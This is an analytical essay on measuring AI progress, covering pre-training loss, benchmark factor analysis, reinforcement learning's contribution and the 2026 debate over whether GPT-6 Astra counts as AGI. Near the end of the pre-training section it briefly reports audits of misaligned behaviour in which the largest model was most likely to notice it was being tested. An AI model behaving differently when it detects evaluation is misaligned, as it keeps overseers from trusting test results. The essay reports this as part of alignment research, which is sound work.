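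The average also gives every token the same weight. A model that fails to predict the word "not" in a medical instruction may not have a higher loss than one that picks the wrong synonym. Conversely, Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

The loss also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast that the next model's loss will be 0.05 lower, for example, but they have to test the model separately to find out whether it can plan a project.

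### A general factor across benchmarks

In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed *g*, a general factor in human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for an equivalent in AI models, a single number for each model that would summarise most of the differences between models.

The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, that sum's share of the variation is

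share = (1 + (K − 1) × r)/K

With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, the share is 92.5%. With four unrelated tests it is 25%, the lowest possible value.

The data cover 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro, and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of the most common tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounts for 90% of the variation in these scores. This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything, and removing that trend lowers the figure to 77%. In people, one factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

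The factor's share then changed over time. These figures leave out the science test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With the science test included, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. The first and last periods contain too few models for a statistical test, so the "rise" in the title depends on three models and the lowest figure depends on four. The paper attributes the peak to companies all scaling up the same recipe, and the decline to new designs, reasoning models, tools and specialised training in code.

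A real decline would mean that a model's score on one test had become a worse guide to its scores on the others, not that models had become less general. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on each of two tests, so that one factor explains all the differences. Their successors score 90, 92 and 94 on the first test and 93, 90 and 93 on the second. The correlation is now zero, but every successor is better at both tests. Something similar may have happened here, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the middle periods. Correlations tend to weaken when scores bunch together near the top of a test, or when models come from a shorter span of time, as in the third period. The main significance tests show that a general factor existed in both middle periods, but they do not show that it shrank.

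The paper also reports that gains in one area lead to losses in another, but the negative average correlation it found is not evidence of this. After the general factor is subtracted, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are negative, and the average is −0.24. The five tests count almost equally in the factor, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's own average. What remains for each model must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be near −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like.

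Nor can these data show what caused any of the changes, because pre-training, post-training and tools all changed together.

### The end of pre-training "as we know it"

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever predicted that pre-training as people then knew it would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors. He also showed a graph of brain size against body size. Human ancestors follow a steeper line on it than other mammals, which he took as a sign that a different kind of scaling could exist.

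Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows why a shortage of data would matter. If Chinchilla's developers could get only 1.4 trillion tokens, a model ten times as large would have a loss of 1.89, and an infinitely large one would still have a loss of 1.85. With enough data, ten times the compute would bring the loss almost as low as the infinitely large model's. Developers were not close to running out of data in 2024, but the largest training sets were already more than ten times the size of Chinchilla's. The formula measures data only by the number of tokens, so it doesn't rule out progress from better text.

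Others thought the slowdown had already begun. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall", with companies turning to reasoning models instead. Figures that OpenAI published almost two years later largely support this for its own models. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of its models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5.

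Capability kept rising during that period. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of an article by Kaplan. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
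| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because they use different test data and, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic splits each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Within each company, though, the table helps separate the effects of the training stages. OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. Better prediction cannot explain that lead, which must come mostly from RL and from the reasoning o1 does before answering. GPT-4.5 shows that pre-training helps too, since it wasn't a reasoning model but had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher.

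An index total measures the level of ability rather than its breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain score measures breadth better, and it more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. A loss measured on code would not reflect the part of that gain that came from seeing and hearing. So models can become considerably broader with little change in the usual measure of pre-training.

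### Does reinforcement learning give narrower gains?

Because RL depends on scored tasks, one might expect it to improve only the abilities that developers choose to train, mostly mathematics and code. In his 2025 interview, Sutskever said he suspected that companies pick training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

The evidence for this is mixed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by RL generalised well to other subjects. Those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost general abilities, so in that experiment at least, the narrowness came from the fine-tuning.

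How well RL works also depends on the model's earlier training. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the same RL training in mathematics to two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Qwen's answers gradually grew longer, and its scores rose substantially on both easy and hard problems. Llama tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. It improved only slightly, and it got worse on one set of school mathematics problems, so the training did not carry over even to an easier kind of mathematics.

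Wang and colleagues then changed Llama's earlier training:

1. They trained it on 200 billion more tokens of selected text, mainly mathematics, which raised its scores by 10–20% before any RL.

2. They trained three versions on a further 20 billion tokens each, with short worked solutions, long ones or both.

3. They applied RL to each version. The resulting models performed about as well as Qwen models of the same size after RL.

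The choice of text made a large difference. In smaller trials with 20 billion tokens, one collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains from RL, while another led to only marginal gains and the same repetitive answers. The base model's test scores hardly changed, so some of the benefit showed only once RL began.

Wang and colleagues kept the RL the same and varied the training before it, so their results show that next-token training can determine how much RL achieves. The results don't show that more pre-training makes a model more general, because the models were small, the extra training was mid-training on one subject, and the tests were all in mathematics.

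### Pre-training speeds up again

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then at a rate of 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain about the next one, fell from about 2.5 to 2.1.

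Anthropic's loss followed a similar curve, staying at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then falling to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. An internal model from November reached 0.225. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pre-training had become boring rather than exhausted.

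OpenAI measures its models' loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of this choice. Newer models train on more code, so they might improve on such a test without improving much at anything else. Ivanov's results make this less likely, because he measured open models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that all three correlated strongly with one another.

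The effect on ability is less clear, because a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), but the models that produced those results had also undergone a lot of RL. The loss fell several times faster in 2026, but METR found no comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's capability index, 机器之心 reports.

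RL is the usual explanation for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the index's growth rate to April 2024, around the time reasoning models were about to arrive. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show a single doubling, in late 2025. People usually credit this second speed-up to coding agents, but it could be the result of large-scale RL arriving later at Anthropic. Timing alone can't settle which explanation is right.

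### Better pre-training or more of it?

The old belief was that adding data and compute improves models. Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, both later joined Anthropic. In December 2026 Kaplan, by then its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

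backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes RL. A reply there adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A single training run may therefore be fairly small because companies used a lot of compute to work out how to do it.

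Estimates of algorithmic progress vary with what they cover. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year up to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A result that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later at the threefold rate, and about 4 × 10²³ at the 16-fold rate. The higher estimate tracks the model that reached each level with the least compute, often well after the leading models did, so it is weaker evidence of progress at the frontier.

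The effects of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopted the design and scaled up at the same time could not attribute the whole gain to either the design or the added compute.

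Kaplan's statement weakens the idea that generality comes from ever larger training runs, but it doesn't show that pre-training matters less than RL. An algorithmic improvement can be in pre-training, such as a better way to select web pages, or in RL, such as a better way to reward a model. The fall in Anthropic's loss shows that at least some of the progress was in pre-training.

### How much each stage contributes

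Ivanov attempted a direct estimate using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as overall progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

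On this estimate, roughly half of recent progress coincided with better pre-training. This is the best available figure, but it comes from a correlation. A company that improves its pre-training may also improve its RL in the same year, and better base models may improve more from the same RL, as in OctoThinker. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

A more direct test would give base models of different quality the same post-training and then compare their abilities across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic has published a similar comparison, but it measured misaligned behaviour rather than breadth of ability. Four Claude models went through post-training in the same batch, and in automated audits misaligned behaviour became less common as the base models got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan attributes this to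 stronger base models generalising better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

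## Whether AGI has already arrived

By September 2026, some people who build and sell AI systems thought the technology had advanced enough to be called AGI. Their claims differed, and several news reports made them sound firmer than they were.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," but his other remarks were more cautious. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun and "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said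 that AGI was now a mission concept with no contractual role. He had been vaguer in a Stratechery interview before the launch, when he said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion that a period had begun, which is harder to refute than a claim that one model had passed one test. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares its start to that of the smartphone era, when phones lacked many of today's features. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

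Some reporters went further. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that Brockman had told reporters Astra "qualifies", but in the article's quotation Brockman leaves that to the reader before adding "I think we're there." Franzen, in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI. The reporters also used different definitions, so readers of the three articles could have come away with three different ideas of what Brockman thought had happened. Franzen quoted OpenAI's Charter, Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", and Forlini misremembered the Charter as requiring "all" economically valuable work rather than most of it.

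On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted on X that it had taken four years to get from ChatGPT to o1 to GPT-6 Astra, and that AGI had arrived (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). He did not define AGI. It was his second such claim of the year, after one in March about an AI that could start a billion-dollar company. On an August earnings call, he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). An AI that is "general" only for certain tasks sounds much like narrow AI. Huang also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. He may be right, but his interest in selling chips is a reason to want better evidence than his word.

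OpenAI's leaders gave different answers within about ten days. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had just told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, though he expected to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there. Brockman himself had said "70 to 80%" in April, according to Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI*. All three presumably had access to the same unreleased models and test results, so they were probably using the term "AGI" differently.

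### The case that AGI came earlier

In October 2023, before Brockman's claim, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay arguing that the language models of the time were already AGI. They treated generality and level of ability as separate, so a system could be general without being very good. They expected later generations to see the early models much as we see ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable.

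The evidence was that models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. In people, language is more separate from other abilities. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language and reasoning do not separate cleanly in models, so users can ask them for an open-ended range of things.

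The description of the models is right, and the argument fits the term's original role as a contrast with narrow AI. But it sets no minimum level of performance, so a system that attempted everything and did all of it badly would count as AGI. Anyone who accepts this needs another term for a machine that could replace an accountant, which is what most people are asking about.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen set a higher bar in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from the assumption that people have general intelligence. Since people have it in different degrees and with different strengths, they argue, it can't require being good at everything. They conclude that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted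 in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

*Are current large language models already AGI?* sorts its evidence into levels and judges that current models reach the lower ones, which are conversation good enough to pass a Turing test and expert performance. Other researchers at the same university had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test. After talking with a person and with the model for five minutes, judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

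This is a stronger case than the 2023 one because it requires quality as well as breadth. It is also consistent, since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and colleagues propose judging machines the same way. One objection is that the comparison is lopsided, because our idea of intelligence comes from studying people, whereas engineers built language models to predict text. That doesn't settle much, since knowing how a model learned is not the same as knowing what it can do. The objection has more force against inferences from tests, because when a system's abilities are uneven, a good exam result is a weaker guide to its other abilities than it would be for a person.

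### The case that it has not

Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. He told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark may be true of his own work, but not of everyone's. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. OpenAI also reports that Astra improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on large gaps. Whether this new result took a creative spark is a matter of taste.

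Joscha Bach objects that today's models need too much training text and use vast computing power on even the simplest query. Astra's results don't answer this, because they show what the model can do after training, not how much text and computing power it needed.

Gary Marcus refers critics and supporters alike to a list of ten tasks. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Brundage made a bet, at 10:1 odds, on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. In short, the tasks are:

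1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new novel and do the same.
3. Write lively short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
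7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The list is varied and concrete, unlike most definitions, but it is an odd test of human-level intelligence. A reader of the original post objected that tasks 7 to 9 require something close to superintelligence, since hardly anyone can do them. There are only seven other tasks, so a system must do at least one of these three to reach eight. An ordinary adult might manage the first four tasks and fail the rest. Completing eight would be strong evidence of general ability, as intended, but failing to would be very weak evidence against it.

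### Astra at a desk

How well Astra does ordinary computer work matters more to most people. Brockman presented computer use as the main advance, and OpenAI published several results on it.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using desktop software) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
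| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work by typed commands) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a general index) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

吴 takes the lower figures to mean that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but still often fails at long, vaguely defined work. That may well be right, but the percentages alone aren't enough to establish it. OpenAI's announcement gives no human score for AutomationBench, so 41.4% could be well below what a typical office worker would score, or above it. Astra's score is more than double Sol's, and that comparison is easier to interpret. The 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, and partly finished work may be of little use to an employer.

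The last row makes it hard to defend dating AGI to Astra's launch. In OpenAI's own table, Astra ranked below three Claude models on that general index, and those models were already on sale. If Astra's overall level made it AGI, then AGI was already available before Astra launched.

Reliability is another weak point. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Most managers would worry about a person who got one task in ten wrong, and if Astra's success follows the kind of curve METR uses for its time horizons, it would reach that 90% reliability only on tasks of about 18 minutes. This estimate extends the curve beyond the data.

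However, Astra seems better than the previous model at stopping to ask for information it needs. In one comparison, both models were told to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. That makes it less autonomous in a literal sense but better to work with. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and 虎嗅网 notes that nearly all the early praise came from people with advance access or a business relationship with the company.

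There is less evidence from real businesses. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave without question. 虎嗅网 published that figure a week after Astra's launch, so earlier models must have been responsible for most of the failures. In METR's November tests, newer public models were still weaker on tasks that needed judgement.

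### Which tests has anyone run?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference and journal, tried to settle the matter by reviewing the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The proposals it collected vary widely. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, places an agent in automatically generated environments and adapts to the agent's speed and level, somewhat as Legg and Hutter's formula would require. Other proposals involve driving, Atari games, robots in unfamiliar places, and machines that run their own laboratory experiments.

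The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. OpenAI's launch results include nothing on the coffee test, the robot college student test or Nilsson's employment test, all of which involve physical work or a body. They also omit GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which is strange because GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its own definition of AGI. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in late October that the omission of GDPval leaves open whether Astra meets the economic standard in the Charter.

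The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI could perhaps count the two models together under the Charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but someone asking whether Astra itself is AGI can't count the other model's work.

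### One system, thirteen definitions

The table applies the main definitions to Astra. "Not tested" means that nobody has published enough evidence to decide.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Writes, codes, proves theorems, transcribes sheet music, uses software | Met |
| DeepMind's "Emerging" level | At least an unskilled person's performance across a wide range | The same range, much of it at a higher level | Met |
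| Chen and colleagues | Human-like conversation and expert performance in several fields | An earlier GPT model passed a Turing test; Astra scored 96% on graduate-level science questions | Met |
| Altman's 2025 description | Complex problems at human level in many fields | 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, plus strong results in law, coding and science | Met |
| Nilsson's employment test | Acceptable work in the jobs people ordinarily do | No body, so no dishwashing or roofing | Not met |
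| Gubrud, 1997 | Usable wherever industry or the military needs a human mind | No published trials in mines, factories or aircraft | Not tested |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Learning to solve problems unknown when it was built, with some self-understanding | Learned new games, but nobody has measured self-understanding | Not tested |
| OpenAI's Charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval score, and no human baseline for AutomationBench | Not tested |
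| DeepMind's "Competent" level | The median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No study covers enough tasks | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in all ten domains | Published scores stop at GPT-5 | Not tested |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a person can learn, as efficiently | Matches people at short games; no evidence on skills that take months | Not tested |
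| Hassabis | Every human mental ability, including great invention | Nobody has published a run of the Einstein test | Not tested |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten tasks | Evidence on a few tasks, but no verdict from judges | Not tested |

Most of the verdicts are "not tested", which gives little support to those who announced AGI in September or to those who flatly denied it. Astra would probably fall short on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory and Astra seems to have only a partial remedy. 虎嗅网 notes that Astra discards the notation it invents for each game and can't build on it in the next. A guess about the Charter's definition would be much less reliable, because the answer depends on which jobs count and how much help is allowed.

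Earlier models probably met the four definitions that Astra meets. Models from 2023 met the first two, and seven months before Astra's launch, Chen and colleagues judged that existing models met theirs. The best reasoning models probably fitted Altman's 2025 description soon after he wrote it. Astra did provide much stronger evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games, but the organisation that built the test for this says it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. So it is hard to find a definition under which AGI arrived in September 2026.

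### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether the two sides would predict different results from the same experiment. Agüera y Arcas and Bach agree that current models have read far more than any person and can attempt almost any task in text. They would probably make similar predictions about how Astra would do on a new exam. They disagree because one judges AGI by breadth and the other by how efficiently a system learns, so no further test of Astra could settle the dispute. The disagreement between Brockman and Altman looks similar.

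Other disagreements are about facts. If one person believes that Astra can already run a small office for a year and another believes it would fail within a month, an employer could find out who is right. Tests could also show whether Astra could match the median accountant, whether its notes would let it improve at a job over six months, and whether it can come up with a new scientific idea without a mathematician to choose the problem. Bauschard reports that Mike Knoop of ARC Prize regards that last ability as the main one still missing.

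虎嗅网 argues that the dispute shows AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if it had. This assumes they disagree only about facts, but people who want the word to mean different things could keep arguing even if they agreed on what a machine can do. By contrast, 吴 cites a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that AGI may blend into growth that is already under way, so that even in hindsight nobody can find the point where growth sped up.

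### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its conclusion. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes Chen and colleagues, who complain about sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines can already do. Chen and colleagues call this dogma rather than science.

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be only a chess player. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, few people concluded that it was intelligent, and they had good reason, since they could see that it did nothing else. Hofstadter's prediction had been wrong, and chess stopped being a good test. IQ tests have a similar problem. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average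 on some of them, but it could only answer IQ questions.

The Turing test is a harder case, because critics often dismiss it now that machines pass it. But doubts about it go back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that convinced some users it understood them by turning their statements into questions. In the 2025 study, judges took ELIZA for the human slightly more often than they did GPT-4o, even though ELIZA is only a few hundred lines of rules, so the test is measuring something other than general intelligence.

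In 2022 Marcus named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. His 2024 list dropped the kitchen, which made it easier for software, and added the prize-winning book, screenplay and discovery, which made it much harder. To his credit, he set the new list three years before the deadline and bet on it, so he can't easily change it again once the results are known.

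Stating a test's limits in advance also helps. When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* included the caveat that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. Astra now scores 95%, and anyone who took that position can still deny that it is AGI without changing their standard.

Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. Researchers once expected an AGI to handle physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. In 1970, Marvin Minsky included greasing a car among the things a generally intelligent machine would soon do, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. Leaving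 out physical work is reasonable for someone who wants to understand thinking, but less so for a company that then talks about most economically valuable work, much of which is manual.

OpenAI lowered its written bar for AGI from "outperform humans" in 2018 to "human level, in many fields" in 2025. Brockman's descriptions of AGI as an "era" and a "spiritual concept" are harder to dispute because they set no test that a system could fail. Huang twice declared that AGI had arrived, on different grounds, and dismissed the whole idea in between. In Musser's view, the AI field used to redraw the line between machines and people to keep them apart, but the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Companies also sometimes raise the bar. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and the companies' own talk has encouraged that.

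Changing a test is justified when someone can point to a system that passed the old test and show what that system still can't do, as with Deep Blue. The change is suspect when the new test would also exclude most people, or when the only objection to the old one is that a machine passed it. Someone who makes a test easier should likewise name the requirement they are dropping and stop making claims that depend on it.

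In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Andrew Ng describes his proposed "Turing-AGI Test", which would make such changes less necessary. A judge designs an experience for the AI and a human subject without revealing it to either beforehand. The content changes from year to year under the same rule, so developers can't train for a fixed set of questions and critics don't need to write new tests. The result would depend heavily on the judges, since a lenient judge and a hostile one could design very different experiences for the same machine.
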